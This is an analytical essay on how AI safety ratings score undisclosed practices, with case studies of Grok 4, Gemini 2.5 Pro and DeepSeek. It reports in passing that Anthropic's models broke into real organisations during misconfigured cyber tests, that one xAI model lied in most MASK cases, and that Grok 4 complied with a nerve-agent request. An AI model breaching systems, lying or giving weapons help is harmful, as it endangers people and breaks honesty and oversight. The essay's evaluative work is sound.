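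On another indicator, the White House study already gives companies credit for sharing undisclosed information. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned a point for sharing information with the government because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The criteria required that this information not be public. The raters needed evidence that a lasting channel existed, but did not need to see the information itself.

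### How long a zero lasts

By March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off, twelve AI companies had published policies on severe risks from their models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven covered the security of model weights. Those eleven included the policies of Meta, Cohere and Nvidia, and Wang and colleagues had given all three companies zeros on this subject.

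The zeros may have been correct when the raters gave them, and the new policies might not have changed them. The policies describe what companies will do, and Meta had already received two zeros for describing an intention. Many of the measures also take effect only when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. But the policies, like the disclosures in Stanford's 2025 index, weaken the claim that a company cannot discuss weight security in public without endangering it, because eleven companies were now discussing it.

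Unlike a one-off study, a maintained scorecard can take account of such changes, and AI Lab Watch was meant to be one. Zach Stein-Perlman rebuilt it from scratch in May 2025 so that readers could click any row, column or cell of the table to see the material behind it. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

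One reader of the announcement asked why, in that case, the site displayed so many numbers. Another called it silly to give a score based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that more cautious designs would leave out a lot of real information. Someone who had helped design the site said that readers can use the numbers to see where to look, usually where companies differ most or where scores are very high or very low.

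It is sensible to use the White House study's marks this way too. The 17% average for weight security is a poor estimate of how well companies guard their weights, but a reader can follow it to the appendix, which shows that Cohere's audit, Meta's unfulfilled intention and Adobe's silence all received the same zero. This works only while someone keeps the entries current. The AI Lab Watch scores miss anything companies have published about their security since the updates stopped in September 2025.

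## The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings: expert grades on thin evidence

The AI Safety Index has no fixed rule for scoring practices that a company doesn't disclose. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather what evidence they can, and seven outside experts decide how much each gap should count. SaferAI instead scores one document per company, its safety framework, against a fixed list of criteria, so the rating depends on how much the company has put into that document.

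### How the index looks for missing evidence

On 20 April 2026 the institute emailed its 35-question survey to the nine companies in the index, to fill gaps in what they publish. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing (employees reporting danger or wrongdoing). The others cover outside tests of new models, the use of those models inside the company, and safety teams and frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition.

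Replying to the survey can raise a company's grade because it is one of the ten indicators in the index's Information Sharing domain and because the answers serve as evidence in other domains. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers gave Meta and Google DeepMind some credit for giving details in the survey or for publishing something close to a policy, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

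The institute also uses press reports, which it says revealed practices that companies had not disclosed. Such reports can reveal bad practices but rarely good ones, because reporters write about a wrongful-death lawsuit or an employee who lost their job after complaining, and seldom about a security team doing its work. Reporters also pay most attention to famous companies. Reviewers criticised Meta over a $375 million jury finding on children's safety, while nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. This attention may offset a little of the advantage that big companies gain by publishing more.

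When neither source provides enough information, the Future of Life Institute drops the question, as it did for weight security, or narrows it. Its indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations covers only models released to the public, because companies disclose too little about the models they use internally. Even so, the institute admits that its reliance on public information makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation".

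### What an F means

Staff put the evidence into grading sheets, which have a table for each indicator and a column for each company. They record gaps carefully, and may write that a practice is "not mentioned", that they found none, or that the company told them it has none. Reviewers then use the tables to give each company one letter grade per domain. They are asked to grade every company and can choose only the letters A to F, so a reviewer who can't determine a grade can say so only in the comments.

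Each sheet also defines the letter grades. In the Risk Assessment domain, an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". In the Current Harms domain, it means "Widespread failures; minimal or ineffective safeguards; serious harms uncontrolled". Neither definition mentions missing information. DeepSeek got an F for Risk Assessment after staff found nothing on any of the six indicators. That supports "no credible assessment", since outsiders have no reason to trust an assessment they can't find, but it is much weaker evidence that serious harm is uncontrolled.

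Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The institute's staff found no public mention of such testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. All four companies got an F for Risk Assessment. The grade covers six indicators, so some reviewers may have given Z.ai credit for its honesty, but not enough to raise its grade above the other three.

Disclosure can also attract criticism. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed that they pay outside testers, and the report says this limits the testers' independence, naming both companies. Anthropic did not specify whether its testers were financially independent, and the report mentions only "limited disclosure" by unnamed other companies. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished after staff across the company had begun using the model. The report criticises this and recommends that OpenAI assess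 the risks of internal use beforehand. Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not specify the timing of their testing and got no such recommendation. All three companies got a C+ for Risk Assessment, so OpenAI's openness seems to have had little effect on its grade.

The report's summary sometimes claims more than the sheets do. It says that no company put the flagship models in the index through human uplift trials, which test whether people do better at a dangerous task with an AI's help than without it. The sheet supports this for Anthropic, whose evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 did not include such trials. For the other eight companies, it says only that they did not mention any.

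Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing information. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. Alibaba got a higher grade, a D-, even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against an employee who reported sexual assault. It may have earned that grade on another indicator, such as company structure.

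Readers can't see how individual reviewers settled such questions, because the institute keeps their grades confidential and publishes only averages and selected comments. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so one reviewer's interpretation of missing information can considerably affect the average. Suppose five reviewers grade a company that has published nothing. Three give it a D, worth 1.0, and two give it an F, worth 0. The average is 0.6, below the 0.7 needed for a D-, so the company gets an F even though most reviewers gave it a D.

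On one indicator, the institute counts a company's silence in its favor. The indicator concerns whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, which is easy if they can download the weights. If a company says nothing about releasing its weights, the institute assumes they are not public. This is sensible because a public release would be hard to miss.

### Why companies that answer the survey score higher

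The table shows the overall scores, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and results from two benchmarks the index uses. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, both run by Stanford, test how well a model handles harmful requests and similar problems. The best score on each is 1.

| Company | Answered the survey | Overall score | Current Harms grade | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 |
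| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D- | not available | not available |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The five companies that answered scored 1.83 on average, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not answer. The 1.25-point gap is more than a full letter grade.

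Credit for answering the survey explains very little of this gap. If a reviewer weights the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, going from an F to an A on the survey indicator adds 0.4 points to the domain score. The overall score averages six domains, so it rises by only about 0.07. That would still have lifted xAI from 0.65, an F, to just above the 0.7 needed for a D-. But xAI had a D in the previous edition, and a D starts at 1.0, so most of its fall must have other causes. Removing the whole Information Sharing domain leaves the gap almost unchanged, at about 1.26 points when calculated from the published letter grades.

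The answers may also have helped companies by supplying evidence for other domains. If that were the main cause, the gap should be smaller in Current Harms, which covers benchmarks, privacy, safety incidents and military work, because the survey includes little on these subjects. But the gap there is 1.22 points, nearly the same as overall.

Companies that answer may also have better safety practices. The benchmarks help test this because a company can't raise its score by writing more. The companies that answered average 0.90 on HELM Safety and 0.88 on AIR-Bench, excluding Meta, whose new model had no results. The others average 0.83 and 0.70, or 0.88 and 0.80 without Mistral. Alibaba, which did not answer, has the highest HELM Safety score. The companies that answered therefore seem to have somewhat safer models, but the difference is much smaller than the gap in grades. The benchmarks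 also don't measure how a company is run.

Another explanation is that the companies that answered the survey publish a lot anyway. Four of the five that answered have a public safety framework, compared with one of the four that didn't answer. The gap is widest in Risk Assessment, at about 1.5 points, where reviewers rely heavily on what companies write about their own tests. This could be documentation bias, or the companies that test most may also write most about their tests.

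Nine companies are too few to show whether higher scores reflect better safety practices or more publishing. The closest comparison is between Z.ai and Alibaba, two Chinese developers without a public framework. One answered the survey and the other did not, yet their scores are 0.88 and 0.87. This suggests that answering the survey does little by itself to raise the score of a company that publishes little elsewhere.

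The Future of Life Institute published earlier editions in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025, so if that pattern holds, the next would come out around December 2026. If xAI answers the survey again, it would still be hard to tell whether its answers changed its grade, because reviewers also faulted xAI over gaps in its testing and reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of minors.

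### Chinese companies and the law

A company's silence may also reflect the country it works in. American companies often make voluntary safety commitments and publish documents to support them. Chinese law requires companies to file details of their algorithms with regulators, assess the security of their services before release and label AI-generated content. Raters who look for voluntary commitments will therefore find fewer in China, even where the government requires the same practice.

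For this reason the grading sheets contain a section on Chinese regulation, which the institute says should reduce bias in grading and help reviewers who know less about recent Chinese law. It explains how much force five kinds of rule have:

- National laws and regulations matter most, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service.
- Local regulations mostly promote the industry and work through subsidies and other benefits.
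- Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the law, so most companies follow them.
- Draft rules have no legal force but show companies what is coming.
- Policy documents set the direction of government support.

The Future of Life Institute does not tell reviewers how to weigh all this against a voluntary American commitment. It says it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own promises or draft laws and standards not yet in force.

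The section makes the most difference where a law covers the indicator. On watermarking, the sheet gives DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba a joint "Yes" because the Chinese government enforces a national standard that requires labels on AI-generated content. For Mistral, the sheet records that staff found nothing. The institute has in effect filled in the Chinese companies' missing information with an estimate based on what the law requires rather than what similar companies do. This is a reasonable guess when a regulator can impose heavy penalties, but a rater could also test it by generating images and looking for labels.

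Chinese law is much less useful for judging whether companies test for dangerous capabilities. No binding national rule requires them to assess extreme risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. A draft standard from Shanghai lists several such risks but sets out tests only for cyberattacks. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk applications, but its rule doesn't cover models from the three Chinese companies in the index, which are based elsewhere. Reviewers therefore had no legal reason to assume that the companies had done this testing, and all three got an F for Risk Assessment.

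Using legal requirements to fill gaps in disclosure also changes what a grade measures. The report says that the ratings of all three companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". Legally required practices should count as much as voluntary ones in a rating of how well society is protected, but perhaps less in a rating of which company takes safety most seriously. The index seems intended to measure both, and reviewers can grade on either basis.

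### SaferAI scores the document

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used everything companies had published. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence to safety frameworks, partly because some companies publish far more than others and counting everything could favour the larger ones. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 12 frameworks they rated scored from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

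The standard is deliberately far above current practice. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would still get only 51%. A low percentage therefore doesn't mean a framework is poor compared with others in the industry.

The index uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, but its reviewers assign the grades. The table compares the two for the nine companies in the index.

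| Company | SaferAI score | AI Safety Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | no score | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no score | D- |
| DeepSeek | no score | F |
| Mistral | no score | F |

Four of the companies have no SaferAI score because they have not published a framework. The paper names eight such companies in all, six of which had promised to publish one at a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, including Mistral and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI, its older name). If all eight were scored as zero, the median would fall from 18% to about 10.5%. Leaving them out is fair for comparing the content of frameworks, but leaving them out of a ranking of companies rewards the wrong behaviour. Cohere came last because it published a thin framework, while Mistral broke its promise and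 was not ranked.

The index doesn't treat all companies without a framework alike. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. That put them just one step below xAI, which has a framework.

Rating companies on a single document probably reduces the advantage of those that publish a lot. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, so its score may partly reflect familiarity with what the raters look for.

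But how much each document says still matters. Amazon scored 74% for how it protects its models from theft, because its framework spends nearly three pages on the subject and names specific encryption standards. xAI got 0% because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". As with the White House study, a low score for security may reflect secrecy as well as weak protection.

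### A zero for the framework or for the company

A zero from SaferAI means that the framework doesn't mention a criterion, which anyone can confirm by reading it. That makes it more reliable than a zero given after a search of the whole internet. The 12 documents came to a little over 100 pages, so the raters were unlikely to overlook something.

The trouble starts when a reader takes the zero as a statement about the company. Internal audit is a good example. Internal auditors check a company's own controls and, ideally, report to people other than the managers whose work they check. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on this criterion: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. (One passage in the paper says nine, but it gives scores above zero to the other five.)

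Microsoft had the highest score, 50%, for stating that its framework was subject to the company's normal governance, including independent internal audit. Large listed companies such as Amazon, Meta and Nvidia normally have internal auditors too, but did not mention them in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft only half marks because its statement leaves unclear the important point of whether the auditors examine the risks from AI models.

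In some places the paper limits its claims to the frameworks, as when it says that a low score means the framework, "taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk management". Elsewhere it goes further, and one of its headline findings is that independent oversight mechanisms are "largely absent". They are largely absent from the frameworks, but nobody checked whether the companies have them. Similarly, Cohere may well manage risks badly, but its 8% score is evidence only that its framework says little about how it manages them. That may be enough for regulators, since they can't hold a company to a commitment it has never written down.

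### Credit for promises

Scoring a company on its documents can also give it too much credit. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card and that the company's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published the following month, omitted those limits.

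The framework still earned xAI credit for other promises. xAI got 75% for its commitment to protect whistleblowers and 50% for risk culture, partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. The AI Safety Index reviewers, who could also consider what xAI had done, gave it an F for governance and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The two ratings cover different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the whistleblowing score would get a much better impression of xAI than one who saw only the F.

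Companies can also withdraw a promise after raters have scored it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50% for committing to stop development if their safeguards fell short. The raters had assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that made its decision to pause depend partly on competitors' actions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided such pledges. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the highest grade in the domain, a B-, because reviewers judged its framework the most detailed.

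The index gave some credit for written commitments, even to companies without a framework. The report says that signing a set of Chinese industry commitments raised the scores of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and that signing the Seoul commitments raised Mistral's, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic". The effect must have been small, because DeepSeek and Mistral still got an F. Mistral's signature deserves little weight, because the commitments it signed included publishing a framework and it failed to do so.

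SaferAI's method can't detect broken promises, and it doesn't measure whether kept promises do any good. A company could earn high marks for setting a clear limit on dangerous capabilities even if the limit was too high to stop a dangerous model. It could also commit to an outside audit and then choose an auditor who knew little about AI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that detecting them would require access to internal documents and test data. They do mark down vague wording, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". This makes promises easier to check later, but firm wording takes a company no more effort to write.

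The index deals with this better on whistleblowing, where it has three indicators: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. Reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising it, and for other attempts to suppress dissent. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. Reviewers depend on former employees, courts or reporters to reveal this kind of conduct. For a company that attracts little attention, they may have only the policy to judge.

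### Publishing a risk without the dangerous details

Some safety documents would be dangerous to publish in full. For example, a useful analysis of how someone could build a biological weapon with an AI's help might also help them build it. A risk model describes, step by step, how an AI system could lead to a particular harm. An undated score sheet on the Future of Life Institute's website, which uses a version of SaferAI's criteria, gives companies credit for publishing their risk models with "potentially dangerous information redacted".

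Meta scored 90% on this criterion, OpenAI 75%, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 50% each, and xAI 0%. The criterion counts for 40% of a company's score for risk modelling, so a company that removed dangerous details could still do well on a sensitive subject. For example, Meta's framework describes an AI system breaking into a well-defended company network, moving through it and stealing valuable secrets for much less than criminals would charge. Readers can see what Meta is worried about without an attacker learning anything new about how to do it.

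But a rater can't see the removed parts, so a company with a poor analysis could publish an outline and claim that the rest was too dangerous. It would help to require a minimum of visible details, such as who the attacker is, which steps the AI would make easier, and at which step the company expects its safeguards to work. This still wouldn't prove that the hidden analysis is good.

xAI's scores suggest that companies can meet such a standard. On the score sheet it got 1% for risk modelling overall. In Stelling and colleagues' later paper it got 31%, the second-highest score after Meta's 41%, largely because its framework identified five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where its models should not give substantial help. The authors call this the best example of published risk modelling in the industry. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, since Meta's fell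 from 69% to 41% over the same period, but xAI's rose even though the marking had probably become stricter.

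## Safety evaluations run but not published

When a company releases a model without any safety document, readers don't know whether it tested the model, whereas readers of a redacted risk model at least know that an analysis exists. A rater using the zero-credit rule gives the company no credit. In a few cases the company later published results or answered questions about its tests, so it is possible to check whether the zero was accurate.

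Whether a zero is right depends on the indicator. A scorecard might ask whether a company ran dangerous-capability evaluations before release, let outsiders test the model before release, and published the results. A company that says nothing on release day gets a zero on all three, but only the zero for publishing is certain to be right.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, an omission that Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted on his blog. A week after the launch, Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had not answered questions about whether a card existed. A year earlier, the company had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to be open about a model's abilities and risk assessments.

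Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a safety report "reckless". He accepted that Google and OpenAI also had problems with safety reports, but Futurism quoted him as saying that they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings, and that "xAI does not". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Hendrycks was probably in a position to know, since he co-wrote several of the benchmarks that xAI later reported, but as an adviser he also had a reason to defend the company.

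His reply would not have earned xAI a point under the White House study's rules, but reviewers for the AI Safety Index, who also see press reports, could have considered it. The index's July 2025 edition was out by July 17, so xAI received its grades before outsiders could see any test results.

On 20 August, about six weeks after the launch, the company published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It had removed the model's safeguards to measure what the model could do without them:

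| Test | What it measures | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | Solving problems in virology lab work | 60–71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in biology lab protocols | 44–47% | 38.4% |
| CyBench | Solving 40 hacking challenges without hints | 43% | not given |

The ranges cover the two versions of Grok 4 that xAI sells. xAI also wrote that outside testers had found the model worse than a human professional at carrying out a whole cyberattack, and that the company had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

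Hendrycks was therefore right that xAI tests for dangerous capabilities, and a zero on that point would have been wrong if the indicator ignored timing. It is unclear whether xAI ran the tests before the release, because it didn't date them in the card. Its later documents only hint at the answer. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) that it had evaluated that model "prior to release". In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025), it described its pre-deployment testing as "largely similar" to what it had reported for Grok 4.

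Whether xAI tested Grok 4 before or after releasing it, the timing reflects poorly on the company. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog of Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, argues that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at release. If that is correct and xAI had already run the tests, it released the model without meaningful safeguards despite knowing that it beat experts on virology questions. If xAI ran the tests afterwards, Marks was right about the lack of testing before release. The claim about safeguards rests on outsiders' informal attempts to get harmful answers, which are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but xAI has published nothing that contradicts it.

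AI Lab Watch also found that xAI had deleted a paragraph from the original card on 21 or 22 August without changing the card's date. The paragraph described tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to it, the institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other companies' leading models did. xAI kept the claim that outside testing showed limited cyberattack ability but no longer named the tester. AI Lab Watch doesn't know why xAI made these changes.

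On 20 August, xAI's model card named a government body that had tested the model, but xAI had deleted that paragraph by 23 August. A rater could therefore have given xAI a point for this testing on the first date but not on the second. Raters who save a copy of each document would catch the change. Deleting the paragraph doesn't undo the test, so the fair score for outside testing probably stayed the same, but xAI deserves to lose credit for openness.

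### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released more information than xAI, and sooner, but in stages. The table shows how the evidence available to a rater changed over five months in 2025.

| Date | What Google did or said | What a rater could credit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no safety document | Nothing |
| 3 April | Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests | A claim of testing by a named manager |
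| 9 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release, but did not say whether the UK institute had been involved | The same claim, a little more specific |
| 16 April | Published a model card with a brief section on safety tests | A model card, but no full report on dangerous capabilities |
| 28 April | Added details of specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them | Dangerous-capability results and some outside testing |
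| 29 August | Had told TIME that the UK institute received the model only after its release | No testing by the UK institute before release |

In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* of 16 April 2025, Google promised that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". It published the full results 12 days later, 34 days after releasing the model. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but had not reached a dangerous level.

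Doshi explained the delay by saying that Google releases experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and publishes a model card when the model goes into full production. But by then Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, so the release was hard to distinguish from a launch.

In an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, about 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked it to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for its safety reports, and disclose which outside bodies test each model and when. PauseAI UK, a group campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development, published the letter on 29 August as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, gives the number of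 lawmakers as 60, while the campaign's own page lists 63.

The campaign's background document, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, makes two accusations. The first is that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because it published its first report weeks late and did not mention outside tests in it. The second is that Google explicitly broke its promise to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in testing, because it would not answer when reporters asked. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It has a fair defence to the first accusation, because the promise concerns testing, not publishing, and calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The second is harder to answer, because Google could have kept that promise with a single sentence.

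A zero for published results was right on release day but out of date by the end of April. A zero for internal tests before release was probably wrong, since Google told two news organisations in early April that it had run them and later published results, though the main evidence for the timing is still Google's own word. A zero for testing by the UK institute before release was right, as Google confirmed that the institute had received the model only after release. Raters could easily have got this wrong in August, because Google's statement to TIME had first listed the institute among those that check its models and added that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but TIME does not give the dates of their access.

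Google's case was not unusual. According to TIME, OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025, said it had tested the tool rigorously, and published the safety report 22 days later. A rater whose cut-off fell within those 22 days would have scored OpenAI differently from one who looked a month later. Both Google and xAI now publish more. In November 2025, Google DeepMind issued a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers xAI's assessments of weapons-related abilities, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

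### DeepSeek

Nobody has yet been able to check whether DeepSeek runs safety tests that it does not publish. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for "frontier risks", in particular the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek had not published the results, and the newspaper could not establish which models were tested or when.

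The same month, the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model it had released in January. In a supplement on safety, the company compares R1 with other developers' models and rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tests mostly measure how often a model gives harmful or biased answers. They don't show whether R1 could copy itself or break into a network, so they neither confirm nor contradict the newspaper's source.

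A zero for published safety tests was right on the day R1 was released, but it no longer applied eight months later, when the paper provided partial evidence of testing. Whether a zero is right for dangerous-capability evaluations is unresolved, since the Future of Life Institute's staff still found nothing about them for the 2026 index.

DeepSeek's silence matters more than xAI's did in one respect, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its model weights and so can't add a filter after release as xAI did. If it has tests that show a dangerous ability, it must act before it publishes the weights. But outsiders can test a downloaded model themselves, which makes the model's abilities easier to check than the company's internal procedures.

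### Companies that admit a gap

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". Fortune questioned this reasoning because OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. A zero for publishing a safety report was correct because OpenAI had confirmed that it would not publish one, but its statement did not say which tests it had run internally.

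xAI disclosed in the Grok 4 card that it doesn't test for radiological or nuclear dangers. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information, so a model is less likely to learn it, and that they also monitor nuclear materials closely. AI Lab Watch thought that Grok 4 probably did lack such abilities but objected that, by this reasoning, no future model would ever need testing either. The disclosure lets readers have this argument, though the zero-credit rule gives no points for it.

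In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents of this kind. In its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

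Before July, a rater would have correctly given Anthropic a point for running cyber evaluations. But the indicator did not cover whether the tests were safe to run, so a company could earn the point despite a serious failure. On a yes-or-no indicator, Anthropic could also have kept its point by saying nothing about the failure, since it ran the tests either way. Its disclosure would lower its score only if raters also assessed how well a company contains its tests.

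### What an unpublished evaluation is worth

Marks asked which undisclosed tests xAI ran, whether it ran them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Hendrycks's statement that tests existed answered none of these questions. Futurism argued that it doesn't matter much whether xAI tested Grok 4 if the company didn't publish a card.

Raters have good reasons to discount a test that outsiders can't check. A test for dangerous abilities reveals only those the testers manage to draw out of the model, so a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. The company also has a reason to stop testing early, because it wants to release the model. If it publishes its methods, outsiders can look for such flaws.

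xAI reported that Grok 4, with its new safeguards, answered almost none of the harmful requests in its test set. AI Lab Watch found that shortly after the model card came out, Grok 4 still complied with a request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent. It suggested that the test set might contain only requests in which the user openly states a harmful purpose, which fits xAI's description of them as "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes. Readers could spot the problem only because xAI had described the test.

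One argument for crediting unpublished evaluations is that they can still protect people. If a company finds that its model can help make a pathogen, it can delay the release, add a filter or remove the ability, and the public is safer even if it never hears about the finding. On this view, the test's value comes from the decision that follows it. Publication is also valuable, but it is a separate practice and should have its own indicator.

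A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let q be the chance that the company's tests detect a dangerous ability, and a the chance that it acts on what it finds. The chance that testing leads to a safeguard is then

V = q × a.

Suppose a company's private tests detect a dangerous ability 80% of the time and the company acts on half of its findings. It then has a 40% chance of detecting the ability and acting on it, compared with zero if it ran no tests. If publication put enough pressure on the company to act on 90% of its findings, that chance would rise to 72%. But if the company also ran easier tests because the results would be published, and its detection rate fell to 40%, the chance would be 36%, slightly worse than with private testing. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement depends on whether publication makes companies act on bad results and whether it makes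 them test less rigorously.

xAI's framework requires a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied in 71.9% of cases. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports the breach, citing xAI's own model card. Publication made the failure visible but did not stop the release. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that people would use it mainly for coding, but the framework makes no exception on either ground.

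There is little public evidence on the second question, since outsiders cannot see which tests a company decided not to run. A milder worry is that some companies would rush their tests if they had to publish full results on release day, as critics of Google wanted. Giving them a few weeks after release would reduce that pressure, but the public would be using the model before outsiders could examine the evidence. The lawmakers' request for a published timetable is a sensible compromise, because it would let a rater tell a late report from one that is never coming.

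Raters could also give a small amount of credit when a named person with access claims that tests took place. Results published later gave some support to Doshi's claim about Gemini and Hendrycks's claim about Grok 4, but no published results have supported the unnamed source's claim about DeepSeek. A named person's claim deserves more weight than an anonymous one because the person risks their reputation if it is false. Two cases are too few to establish how reliable such claims are, and both companies were under public pressure to produce the evidence. The credit should be well short of full marks, because outsiders could not learn from either claim how good the tests were or, in xAI's case, whether they had made any difference to the release.

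## What silence reveals: disclosure theory and experiments

Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro turned out to have had at least some testing that their developers hadn't disclosed, but a rater can't tell from two cases how often that happens. That depends mainly on how common a practice is and how willing the companies that have it are to disclose it.

### The chance that a silent company has the practice

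Let p be the share of companies that have a practice, and d the chance that a company with the practice publishes it. Assume for now that companies without it say nothing. A randomly chosen company has the practice and stays silent with probability p(1 − d). It lacks the practice, and so stays silent, with probability 1 − p. The chance that a silent company has the practice is therefore

P(practice | silence) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

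Suppose 70 of 100 companies have the practice. If nine in ten of them publish it, the silent companies are the seven that don't and the 30 without the practice, so about 19% of silent companies have it. If only one in ten publishes it, 63 of the 93 silent companies have it, or about 68%. The zero-credit rule is therefore nearly right for practices that companies like to advertise and badly wrong for those they have reason to hide.

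The table gives the chance that a silent company has the practice for other values.

| Companies that have the practice | One in ten publishes it | Half publish it | Nine in ten publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 70% | 68% | 54% | 19% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

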